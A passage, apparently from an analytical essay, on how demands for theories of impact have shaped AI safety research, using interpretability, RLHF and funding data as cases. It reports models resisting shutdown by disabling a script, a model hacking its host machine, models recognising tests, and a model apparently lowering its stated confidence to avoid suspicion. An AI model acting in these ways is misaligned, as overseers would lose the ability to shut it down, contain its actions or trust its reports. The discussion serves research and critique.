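Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both studies, so the two aren't fully independent. Other researchers' negative results on related tasks, such as steering models and making them forget things, also influenced Smith and colleagues. One reader objected that even a perfect autoencoder might have failed the 113-dataset test, because whether one sentence follows from another may depend on more simple concepts than the probe could use, and the test used the same layer of the model for every task. Someone replied that the results didn't matter much if people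 wanted autoencoders only for finding things they weren't looking for. The DeepMind team still considers them useful for that.

The DeepMind team learned a similar lesson from the work of Lindsey's group on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The group found the pattern it subtracted by comparing activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts. Autoencoders did no better than this simple method, although the team says it would have expected them to make the job easier. The rise in measured bad behaviour from 0 to roughly 8% could be misleading, because the pattern may have contained something that caused bad behaviour. The team doesn't think this happened, but says researchers need to check for it.

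### DeepMind's change of approach

The Google DeepMind team cut back its autoencoder research in March 2025 and announced a broader change of approach on 1 December. It no longer aims to reverse-engineer whole networks. Instead, it tries the simplest methods first and judges its progress by proxy tasks. Ngo criticised this change for steering people away from important science.

The simplest way to study a model's behaviour is sometimes to read its outputs and change its prompt, without looking inside it. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro learned while solving maths problems that it would shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction mattered more. Once the prompt said clearly that shutdown came first, the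 model always complied. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification, so confusion may not explain every case.

When critics say the team prefers quick wins to breakthroughs, it replies, "We think this might be true!" It agrees that some of the field should do purely curiosity-driven work, though its members disagree about how much. But it expects the field to do too much of this work because so many researchers enjoy it, so it wants the typical researcher to move towards practical problems. It also argues that persisting with a great idea is easier than knowing which ideas are great. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Nanda described moving from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

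Defenders of impact demands can fairly call the autoencoder episode an example of research becoming irrelevant. Skilled people spent much of a year improving a score that turned out to have little to do with usefulness. But they were trying to improve a fixed measure rather than simply following their curiosity, much like Lehman and Stanley's robots, which scored well by getting stuck close to their destination.

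Autoencoders also had a good theory of impact. Being able to read any activation would have made many interpretability tasks much easier, including looking for deception. A reviewer in early 2024 who asked how the work could make AI safer would have received a sensible answer, but might have caught the problem by asking what autoencoders could do better than a linear probe.

### The case for full understanding

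Gao defended the more ambitious goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compared studying a model's behaviour to finding a bug by printing a program's values one at a time. Each printout gives little information, and together they can be misleading. A debugger shows what the program is doing inside, and often reveals that several of the programmer's assumptions were wrong. Likewise, a scheming model and a cooperative one may behave the same way, so researchers may have to look inside to tell them apart.

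Gao also expects advanced AI to be very different from today's models. A programmer who fixes a problem by changing settings until it goes away doesn't know what might bring it back. Similarly, researchers have a better chance of predicting when an alignment method will stop working if they know why it works.

His team's most recent evidence came from small language models trained on Python code. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of the models' weights (the strengths of the connections between neurons) to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they removed every part of the model that the task didn't need, leaving what they called a circuit. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

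One circuit closes a piece of quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. It has 12 parts and nine connections:

1. One neuron near the start of the network responds to any opening quotation mark.
2. Another responds positively to a double mark and negatively to a single one.
3. A later part of the network uses the first signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second signal to the end of the text.
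4. The model uses the copied signal to predict the matching mark.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and uses a high average as a sign that one list is inside another. Gao and colleagues realised that long lists should therefore make it fail. Two opening brackets among ten pieces of text give an average of 0.2, but among 100 pieces they give only 0.02. When the researchers tested long lists, the model used one closing bracket where it needed two. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

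This is good evidence that the researchers understood the circuit, because they used their explanation to predict a failure they hadn't yet seen. The DeepMind team would accept this evidence too, since they count inputs designed to test an explanation as a kind of proxy task. The two sides disagree more about how soon the tests should relate to safety than about whether to test their work.

But these circuits come from models far less capable than frontier models. The researchers chose three tasks because their circuits looked simple, and each still took about a day to interpret. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match frontier models. They hope to find patterns that also occur in larger models, or to train a sparse model that imitates a frontier model on a narrow subject such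 as deception.

### Can the field check itself?

Gao agrees with DeepMind that a field needs feedback, and thinks ambitious interpretability already has it. For instance, researchers can replace part of a network's activity with what their explanation predicts and check whether the network still works. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests they can think of, so they use weaker ones. Gao wants them to move to stricter tests as their methods improve, but admits that they have little incentive to, because a stricter test makes new results look less impressive.

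*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to worry about weaker tests. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard statistics picked out parts of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. Interpretability methods can likewise produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything. Méloux and colleagues say this can happen with probes, autoencoders and even experiments that change the network. They want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives, much as Kantamneni and colleagues compared autoencoders with ordinary methods.

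A commenter on Gao's post argued that nobody can fully understand a large model, because it contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. Answering one question at a time doesn't solve this, because to be certain of an answer you would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere else in the model that could make it wrong. Approximate answers are more realistic, but they are also hard to get, partly because other components can compensate when a researcher disables one. The commenter also wondered why anyone who settled for approximate answers would still call the work ambitious.

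Gao accepts that full understanding might be impossible, but thinks the benefits would be large enough to justify trying. The commenter also wanted the research to continue and thought many of its methods were more likely to work on very different future systems.

Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who works on interpretability, makes a more general argument against dismissing the field. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he recalls that many researchers once mocked neural networks as a dead end, and that reinforcement learning was deeply unfashionable until 2022. He also mentions number theory before modern encryption, and all three examples, like Flexner's, are successes.

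However, Potts thinks interpretability "has not really come close" to making AI safer. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour and, as far as the public knows, fixed it without studying its circuits. Potts would still invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to fail eventually. He also advises the field to "diversify away from AI safety". That makes sense for someone who values the science for its own sake, but it gives a safety funder a reason to let others pay for some of the research.

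### Results in 2026

Both approaches have produced results since then. *The Story So Far* describes how Anthropic used several interpretability tools to test its Claude Mythos Preview model. A linear probe suggested that the model recognised tests 8% to 17% of the time. Suppressing that recognition modestly increased some kinds of bad behaviour, such as cooperating with harmful instructions, but had little effect on deception or power-seeking.

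Anthropic also used a sparse autoencoder to study cases where the model took overly aggressive actions, such as hacking the computer it was running on. The autoencoder found features related to security risks and unsafe code. When researchers blocked those features, the model became more aggressive, apparently because the features had been restraining it. The features did affect the behavior, but people who understood only part of the mechanism could easily have made the model less safe. This supports Gao's case for deeper understanding.

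A newer tool, the activation verbalizer, is an AI model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary English. In one test, Mythos came across the answers by accident and then gave a correct answer with low confidence. According to the verbalizer's output, Mythos had decided to report low confidence to avoid looking suspicious. But a verbalizer's descriptions can contain fabrications, and nobody can see how it produces them.

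*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 critique of DeepMind's approach, objects to tools like this. It argues that researchers who compete with simpler methods on practical tasks will keep whatever scores well, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. If so, proxy tasks could lead researchers to repeat the autoencoder mistake while getting better scores. The DeepMind team recognises this danger and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, which would do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

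On the ambitious side, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, unlike those in ordinary models. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, makes the more surprising claim that most whole neurons in ordinary models are understandable without an autoencoder. Cammarata worked on some of the early research that popularized superposition, and now thinks the field misread the main evidence for it.

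Some of the new evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image model in which almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to its design, with its size and training data unchanged, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret. Cammarata also examined the language model Qwen3-32B. According to the summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), about 90% of its neurons seemed to have one main function, and only 2–4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. Sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons.

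If Cammarata is right, researchers built autoencoders to untangle something that was mostly not tangled. But he calls this a working hypothesis, and Goodfire would benefit if it were true. testingthewaters (*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, 2026) expects at least some of the work to carry over to other models, but notes that nobody outside the leading AI companies can check whether it applies to those companies' secret designs. The discovery came from months of looking at neurons and circuits, whereas tests on practical tasks had shown that autoencoders performed badly but not why.

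### Feedback without an impact story

Segerie and Hendrycks can claim to have predicted the trouble. If funders had listened in 2023, they could have avoided much of the spending on autoencoders. But they might also have lost some of the people who later did useful work, since the DeepMind team credits the Sonnet 4.5 result partly to skills that interpretability researchers had developed. It's hard to know how much those skills mattered, because the method was simple.

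The DeepMind team continued its autoencoder research for more than a year after Segerie's critique, then cut back, mainly because its own tests and other people's went badly. The team gave this explanation in hindsight, but the published results support it.

Researchers can also get this kind of feedback without an impact story. They can learn from the test on identifying front-page headlines that autoencoders add nothing, without knowing how identifying headlines would prevent a catastrophe. Gao's team likewise learned whether it understood bracket-counting without saying how that understanding would make AI safer. Even the DeepMind team thinks theories of change probably matter less for researchers whose goal is scientific understanding, though it still considers objective tests vital for them.

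The team keeps its impact stories because a practical test can show that a finding is true without showing that it is important. The team's choice to test probes on harmful requests reflected a view about what AI companies will need. Gao's quotation-mark circuit has passed good tests, but those tests don't show whether work like it will ever help anyone catch a scheming model.

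## Safety research that advanced capabilities

Sparse autoencoders disappointed people because they turned out to have few uses, whereas the worry about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is that it helped advance capabilities. Alignment researchers developed RLHF as a first step towards controlling advanced AI, and they had a theory of impact for it from the beginning. It became one of the techniques behind ChatGPT, whose success drew billions of dollars into capabilities research. People now disagree about whether the habit of producing theories of impact misdirected the field or whether nobody checked the theories properly.

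### Teaching a model what people prefer

RLHF is useful when people can recognise good behaviour but can't write a rule for it. With a language model, it usually works like this:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request.
2. A person says which answer is better.
3. Engineers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, and the gap between two scores sets the predicted chance that a person will prefer the higher one. Equal scores mean 50%, a one-point gap means 73%, and a three-point gap means 95%.
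4. The language model writes many more answers, and training pushes it towards those with high scores. A penalty keeps it from changing too much, because the reward model makes mistakes that the language model could otherwise learn to exploit.

The reward model saves a lot of labour, since people only have to judge a small share of the answers. In 2017 Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, and colleagues used this method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. This took one person about 900 comparisons and less than an hour.

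In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explains that the simplest plausible way to align AI is for people to judge a model's actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train it towards the actions they rate highly. He didn't expect basic versions of this to be enough for very capable AI, because the consequences of actions are hard to judge and because a model might behave well until it had a chance to do serious harm before anyone could react.

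Christiano wanted to work on remedies such as iterated amplification, in which a person uses copies of a model to help judge questions too hard to judge alone. His colleague Geoffrey Irving favoured debate, in which two models argue and a person picks the winner. Both ideas need a model that can learn from expensive human judgements, which most machine learning researchers Christiano talked to before 2017 thought was impractical. His theory of impact was therefore that RLHF would show this kind of learning was practical, and that researchers would then build the better methods on top of it.

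### From OpenAI's safety team to ChatGPT

Christiano hoped to have RLHF working on language models by mid-2018 and a prototype of amplification by the end of that year. Both took about two and a half times as long as he expected. After Irving's team finished its first language model project in 2019, Irving left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over and improved the method until it seemed ready for products. Some of the team later built InstructGPT, which OpenAI released in early 2022. The people OpenAI paid to compare answers preferred a small InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size.

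The other route to ChatGPT went through WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could browse the internet. Much of this history comes from Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) remembers John Schulman, who worked on WebGPT, arguing that it could be seen as an alignment project, roughly because models would be more honest if they could look things up. That persuaded several researchers who cared about alignment to work on it. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, kept the question-and-answer format and the human feedback but dropped the browsing.

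A former member of OpenAI's reinforcement learning team also remembers the argument about honesty, and telling colleagues at the time that it was a bad theory of impact. The claim that ChatGPT reused much of WebGPT's code is only Ngo's understanding, though a researcher from the team described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". Ngo doesn't recall how the ChatGPT team justified the launch in safety terms, or whether it did.

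Building larger models also had a safety rationale. Dario Amodei, who led much of OpenAI's work on scaling before he co-founded Anthropic, told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough for people to discuss human values with it. Ngo understands that Christiano opposed this strategy inside OpenAI and that Irving supported it, but he has had to correct a similar claim. He originally wrote that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back an influential paper on how models improve with scale. He withdrew this when readers told him that OpenAI had delayed the paper for about six months and that Amodei had reportedly opposed publishing it.

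### How much did RLHF speed things up?

Christiano published his assessment in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's launch, and stood by his work. He thought it was hard to make progress on advanced alignment problems without first trying the basic solution, and that RLHF had helped people do so. He also thought RLHF had sped up AI very little, because companies could get nearly the same results by training models to imitate good examples, and somebody would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. In a footnote he added later, he guessed that his work at OpenAI, including on early language models, had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

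Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had brought roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved since GPT-3, and that much of the excitement came from offering it in a free chat window. He complained that if people credited every important event this generously, the effects would add up to far more than the total growth in investment.

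Habryka and Christiano disagreed less once they compared numbers. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was only 2–5% of it. Christiano said he could probably accept that, and estimated that the launch of ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka thought 8 to 16 weeks was more likely, because the new money would go to unusually ambitious research and the launch had started a race between Microsoft and Google. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

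Ngo sides with Habryka, but his two main pieces of evidence are weaker than he suggests. One is his claim that InstructGPT beat a much larger model that had learned from human-written examples, which would show that RLHF adds a lot to imitation. But the InstructGPT paper's main comparison is with plain GPT-3. InstructGPT had learned from both human-written examples and RLHF, so that comparison doesn't show how much RLHF added. The researcher Beth Barnes also pointed out that the model had learned to please the same people who were judging it. Ngo later accepted that this could shrink the advantage considerably.

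Ngo's other evidence is the Bing chatbot that Microsoft launched in February 2023, which insulted and threatened some of its users. He says that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF on it, so it shows what ChatGPT might have been like without RLHF. Habryka made the same argument in a comment on Christiano's post, relying on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot. Someone else replied that Microsoft had probably just done the ordinary training badly.

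Christiano thought a better argument against his team was that safety researchers had helped to train large language models in the first place. He also admitted that he had seriously miscalculated by expecting debate and similar methods to start working on models roughly a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. The team could therefore have let other people develop RLHF and worked on something better suited to small models in the meantime.

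The weak part of the theory of impact for RLHF was its reliance on other methods following in time. RLHF worked, but those methods were late. Ngo goes further and says that, to a first approximation, they never came. A reviewer in 2017 couldn't have known how large the models would have to be, but could have asked what the team would do if companies started using RLHF before debate worked.

### A reason for every project

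Ngo thinks the main problem was the habit of justifying research by its consequences. Much of the field planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities. But the future could go many ways, and it is hard to say what would have happened without a given project, so someone who already wants to do the project can pick the possibilities that make it look good. People can do this without lying, and may come to believe their own justification.

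Suppose a project does one unit of good in three of ten equally likely futures and one unit of harm in the other seven. On average it does 0.4 units of harm. A researcher who describes only the three good futures can give three sensible impact stories, and each may be correct about the future it describes. A reviewer would have to ask about the other seven to notice the problem, and in reality nobody has a complete list of possible futures.

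Ngo also blames the social norms of the alignment community, which discouraged people from publicly accusing powerful figures of bad faith. He includes himself in this. He joined OpenAI largely for the money, prestige and closeness to power, and he once voted down a post about the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies, probably because he feared alienating OpenAI. He calls the overall pattern "pessimization", the tendency of people to produce the opposite of what they say they want.

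A common excuse was that if alignment researchers didn't build something, someone else would. Ngo replies that the "someone else" was often another alignment researcher with the same excuse. After Irving moved to DeepMind, he helped start its first large language model, then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot that used RLHF. Anthropic's first paper described building a general-purpose assistant so that researchers would have something to align. By the end of 2022, safety researchers had worked on ChatGPT-like systems at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic.

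This is Ngo's strongest evidence, because the companies' own papers confirm most of it. But other people could have done the work. Google, for example, announced its LaMDA chatbot in 2021 but kept it from the public. And to know that the safety researchers made things worse overall, you'd have to know what AI would be like if they had stayed away. Ngo doesn't claim to know that. He says he isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. He is confident only that people who pessimize shouldn't have great power.

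### Going faster now to go slower later

Ngo's main example of a flexible impact story is the overhang argument. An overhang is unused capacity that somebody could suddenly put to use. For example, if the world has enough chips to train a much larger model than anyone has tried, a company that decides to spend the money can make a big jump. Some alignment researchers therefore argued that making progress early was safer because it would leave less room for a jump later. Christiano used this argument to defend RLHF. He said he would much rather training a transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because at the higher cost spending would have less room to rise suddenly.

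Suppose hypothetically that the largest model the world's chips could train grows tenfold every two years, and that the dangerous range is between 1,000 and 100,000 times the size of today's largest possible model. The chips would allow training at the bottom of that range in year 6 and at the top in year 10.

| | Enters the range | Reaches the top | Time in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies always build the largest model they can | Year 6 | Year 10 | 4 years |
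| Companies wait, then catch up during year 10 | After year 9 | Year 10 | Less than 1 year |
| As in the first row, but the results attract so much money that growth doubles in speed from year 6 | Year 6 | Year 8 | 2 years |

In the first case, early progress gives researchers at least three more years to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and the most dangerous systems arrive no sooner. If most useful safety work happens during that period, as Christiano expects, early progress is a net benefit. In the last case, researchers still get more time to study such systems than if companies had waited, but the most dangerous systems arrive two years earlier.

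The argument therefore works only if there is a limiting factor that progress can't speed up. Ngo noticed that people always seemed to assume such a factor, but that it was never the one they wanted to work on. Different people used the argument to defend faster algorithmic progress, more investment and greater public awareness of AI. Hardware was the best remaining candidate, and AI companies have since spent enormous sums on chips and data centres. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ngo that faster progress on algorithms would reduce the hardware overhang. Ngo later heard that Altman was planning to raise huge amounts of money for new chip factories, which would increase the overhang. The account of their private conversation rests on Ngo's memory, but he says Altman made the same argument in a blog post.

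One commenter thought Ngo had misunderstood the argument. The commenter wrote that everybody agreed working faster would bring dangerous AI sooner, but that progress would then be slower at each level of capability because fewer chips would exist when AI reached that level. This could be true even if AI mostly improved by rewriting its own software. The commenter conceded that impressive results might undermine the argument by attracting more spending on hardware. Another commenter suspected that AI would start improving itself just as spending on hardware was growing fastest, in which case the attempt to use up the overhang came at almost the worst possible time.

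The overhang argument had some merit, but it depended on a claim about hardware spending that people could have written down and checked. Many of them don't seem to have done so.

### Replies from Marks and Kulveit

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI on tasks they can't easily judge), gave the most detailed defence. He said he would probably have made the same choices as Christiano and ought to rethink his career if those choices had made things worse, but he wasn't convinced that they had. He thought Ngo had carefully listed the ways alignment research sped up AI but assumed its benefits were close to zero.

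Marks thinks progress in alignment inevitably makes AI easier to sell, because many of the faults that customers notice are alignment problems. He can also imagine a much worse present, in which models are more inclined to cause havoc, reason in a form people can't read, or are useless for research that has no simple score. He thinks Christiano's arguments have mostly held up, apart from the ones about overhangs, which now look bad or half-baked to him. He also objects to skipping RLHF and going straight to debate, because if debate seemed to work, nobody would know whether the arguing had helped or the model had just benefited from human feedback.

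Ngo agreed that several things had gone better than expected but attributed most of them to luck. He wouldn't attempt the full comparison Marks wanted, because he didn't think anyone could reliably work out what would otherwise have happened. That is consistent with the rest of his view, but it means he can't show that the impact stories were false, only that people had reasons to believe them whether or not they were true.

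Another reader gave Marks a different reason for doubt, arguing that companies will eventually fix the faults that annoy customers. An alignment researcher who fixes them early would therefore mainly help the company move faster, and would gain no extra time for the harder problems that nobody will pay to solve. A reviewer who asks for a theory of impact can easily follow a story about fixing a fault in today's chatbots, but that is also the kind of work a company is most likely to do without a grant. Someone else replied that making problems clearer still has value, because a fault can be obvious enough for a company to fix but not obvious enough to make governments slow AI down.

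Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, agreed with much of Ngo's history but thought he had underestimated how hard it is to do better. In early 2023, Kulveit's group discussed how to make language models more capable by giving them space to write out their thinking and software that would let them act as agents. The ideas seemed likely to speed up AI, so the group didn't publish them and went on with theory. It got almost no credit for this, and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. (Kulveit says its funding has improved since the beginning of 2026.)

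Requiring impact stories won't fix this, since applicants normally have to describe what a project will do, not what they decided against doing. Funders would also find it hard to reward restraint, because anyone can claim to have had a dangerous idea and kept quiet about it. Kulveit expects that most people who keep giving up money and status will eventually come to believe that the better-paid work is harmless or even helpful. He thinks intelligence doesn't protect against this, because clever people come up with cleverer justifications.

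### Measuring the overlap

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had warned in *Pragmatic AI Safety* that it isn't safe for a large research community to do safety work that also advances capabilities. In 2024 Richard Ren, Hendrycks and others tried to measure how far the two overlap. Their paper, *Safetywashing*, uses a simple method:

1. Run many language models on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning.
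2. Combine the results into one capability score per model, weighting the tests so that the score captures as much as possible of the difference between models.
3. Run the same models on a safety benchmark, such as a test of truthfulness.
4. Check how closely the two rankings match. A correlation of 1 means that they are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

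Suppose five models are numbered from least to most capable. If a safety benchmark ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 from worst to best, the rank correlation between capability and safety score is 0.8. More capable models tend to do better on this benchmark, so a rising score is poor evidence of progress on safety in particular. If another benchmark ranks them 3, 5, 1, 4, 2, the correlation is −0.3, and greater capability doesn't seem to help.

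About half of the safety benchmarks the paper examined correlated highly with general capabilities, according to a comment by one of its authors on Ngo's essay. These included tests of how well a model matches human preferences, which RLHF is meant to improve. The paper recommends that researchers report this correlation instead of relying on verbal arguments that their benchmark matters for safety.

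Checking how closely a safety benchmark's scores correlate with general capabilities would help identify some weak theories of impact. A researcher who plans to make AI safer by raising a score that goes up with every larger model should have to explain why the work is necessary. But a high correlation doesn't show that work on the benchmark speeds up capabilities. It may be high simply because more capable models are better at everything, including answering truthfully.

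A low correlation doesn't prove a project is harmless. If Habryka is right, RLHF sped up AI mostly by making a chatbot people enjoyed using, which attracted investment. A technique could do that without improving a model's mathematics. The published figures are also old by the standards of AI. A reader asked the author for results from 2025 and 2026 models, but nobody in the discussion provided any.

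### Did the stories cause the drift?

Defenders of impact demands can accept most of Ngo's history and draw the opposite conclusion. They can argue that researchers told impact stories but nobody made them defend those stories, and that closer scrutiny would have exposed the weak ones. Ngo himself complains that Christiano didn't write up his reasons for working on RLHF at the time, which made them hard to criticise. Christiano published his full defence five and a half years after the first paper, when ChatGPT was already famous.

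WebGPT fits this reading less well. At least one colleague examined the safety argument for the project and told the people involved that it was wrong, but had no power to stop them, and they built WebGPT anyway. A funder can refuse to pay, but OpenAI could also raise money from investors who didn't need a safety argument, so a refusal might not have changed much.

It also isn't clear that a strict reviewer would have rejected RLHF. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's harshest critics, praised the team's 2020 paper on summarising text because the researchers had realised that their method would break if they pushed the model too hard towards high scores, and had measured when this happened. When a commenter told Ngo about this, he moved a little towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight. Yudkowsky was judging the research in the paper, though,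 not what companies would do with it.

Ngo's reading doesn't easily explain why some researchers withheld their work. Kulveit's group kept its ideas private because of what other people might do with them, and MIRI stopped publishing most of its research by default for the same reason. Thinking about consequences made both groups more cautious. Another commenter mentioned that Christiano and Jacob Hilton, who had worked on WebGPT, left OpenAI for a small organisation that studied alignment theory. That would be surprising if they had mainly wanted money and prestige. Ngo answered that these rewards matter less after a few years at a leading company, which is plausible but would be hard to disprove.

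OpenAI's planning documents from 2017 to 2021 could help settle this. If researchers chose their projects first and found a new theory of impact whenever an old one failed, that would support Ngo. If they kept to one theory with a weak step that nobody asked about, the defenders would have a better case. It would also help to compare alignment researchers who had to justify their work by its impact with others who had similar skills and job offers but didn't have to. If both groups moved towards capabilities work equally often, the requirement probably wasn't the cause.

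Scrutiny could be tested on current research without old documents. Ngo suspects that scalable oversight, the subject Marks works on, could be the next big source of capabilities, because it would let companies train models on tasks that nobody can easily grade. He has a similar worry about training AI to do alignment research. Reviewers could write down now which safety projects they expect companies to use mainly to make AI more capable, and what evidence should make the researchers stop. If the reviewers are right and the researchers stop, that would show scrutiny works. Ngo's case will be much stronger if the evidence appears and the researchers continue with a new justification.

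## Who gets funded and which agendas grow

OpenAI could build WebGPT without convincing any outside funder that it was a good idea. Researchers at nonprofits and universities usually can't do that. Many of them depend on a small number of philanthropic funders, and critics say that by requiring impact stories these funders push everyone towards the same few agendas. This could happen gradually, even if all the funders are honest:

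1. A few funders supply most of the money, and each has its own view of how AI might cause a catastrophe.
2. Reviewers find an impact story more plausible if it fits that view.
3. Applicants see which stories win grants and write similar ones, or choose projects that suit them.
4. The winners hire staff and take on trainees, who learn the winners' problems and methods.
5. Some of the trainees later become reviewers, and the stories they know best are the ones that won.

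Parts of this critique are plausible. MATS modelled its research plan assignment on a grant application, and NIH reviewers were less likely to renew risky projects. But to test the whole critique, you'd need to know who supplies the money, which agendas have the most people, and whether funders' demands are why those agendas have the most people.

### Where the money comes from

Manifund, a platform where researchers post public funding proposals, also keeps a list of philanthropic funders. The November edition of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives these figures:

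| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250 million |
| Longview | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
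| Five smaller funders | $17 million | $53 million |

Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the listed money in 2025, and its share should fall to about 54% in 2026. Much of the fall depends on the OpenAI Foundation, without which Coefficient Giving's 2026 share would be 62%. By November, the foundation still hadn't published a list of its AI grants. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, from July, noted that the other big funders were all longtime funders in the field, so the public's growing interest in AI hadn't yet brought in many new donors.

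The funders also overlap more than they appear to. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also funded $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn, SFF's original donor, funded the rest. Both men are also backing Lightcone Commons.

However, the donors don't make all the decisions. SFF used twelve part-time recommenders in 2026. Lightcone Commons has fifteen evaluators, including Yudkowsky, Ngo and Benson-Tilsen, who have all criticised mainstream alignment research. A researcher who can't convince Coefficient Giving might do better with them, though they have much less money to give.

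A grant package with many supporters can still depend mostly on one of them. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had raised the money from a diverse group in 2025, and named five principal supporters. But Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* records one grant of $28.7 million over three years from Coefficient Giving, listed under the funder's old name. If FAR.AI counted that grant in full, one funder provided as much as 95% of the total.

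### What the funding figures leave out

Manifund calls many of its figures best guesses. Some money appears twice, because one funder on the list may give to another. The totals include policy work, and Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, so some of it probably isn't for AI. SFF's total also covers other causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts the AI share at 86% of $34 million, or about $29 million.

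The funding data has other gaps. Coefficient Giving's public database omits some very large grants, including a $160 million grant it announced in July 2026. There is no 2025 figure for Astralis, although it gave away more than $30 million in its first 18 months. Manifund also leaves out most government funding and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams.

Counting company spending could greatly reduce Coefficient Giving's share of the 2025 total. If companies employed 500 people to make their models behave well, at $500,000 each per year, the total would rise by $250 million and Coefficient Giving's share would fall from 72% to about 50%. It would still be by far the largest source of money for researchers who don't work at a company.

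It's even harder to find out which agendas the money went to. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024. Manifund quotes the funder's 2025 figure as $351 million, about twice as much. But Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* cites an analysis that found only $28 million in recorded technical safety grants from the funder for 2024, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks. The $168 million covers more kinds of work, and some grants may have reached the database late. The 68% suggests a strong preference for measurable work, but the $28 million is only about a sixth of what Coefficient Giving says it committed that year.

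### Which agendas have the most people

Arb Research estimated how many full-time staff worked on most of the agendas in its 2025 review, and often listed who paid for them.

| Agenda | Estimated staff | Funders listed |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment (training current models to behave well) | over 500 | most of the industry |
| Reverse engineering (working out how a network computes its answers) | 100–200 | none |
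| Safeguards (filters and monitors placed around a model) | over 100 | most of the big AI companies |
| Sparse coding (including sparse autoencoders) | 50–100 | roughly everyone |
| Control (getting safe work from a model that may be hostile) | 5–50 | none |
| Natural abstractions (a theory of how minds form concepts) | 1–10 | none |
| Heuristic explanations (mathematical explanations of what networks do) | 1–10 | none |
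| Learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of agents) | 3 | SFF, two British public bodies and Coefficient Giving |

The estimates for eight mostly theoretical agendas add up to between 14 and 73 people, compared with more than 500 for iterative alignment alone. The theoretical total is a little too low because agent foundations has no estimate.

This is weaker evidence for the critics than it seems, because AI companies employ most of the people in the largest agenda, and those people don't have to send Coefficient Giving a theory of impact. The learning-theoretic agenda has only three researchers, but four outside funders, including the biggest one, support its very abstract mathematics. Others may have sought funding for such work and failed.

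Control research fits neither side's argument well. It has a clear theory of impact, because researchers assume that a model is trying to cause harm and study how to stop it. Yet Arb Research found at most 50 people working on it. Coefficient Giving has since granted more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a nonprofit known for control, so the agenda may now be growing because a funder liked its theory of impact.

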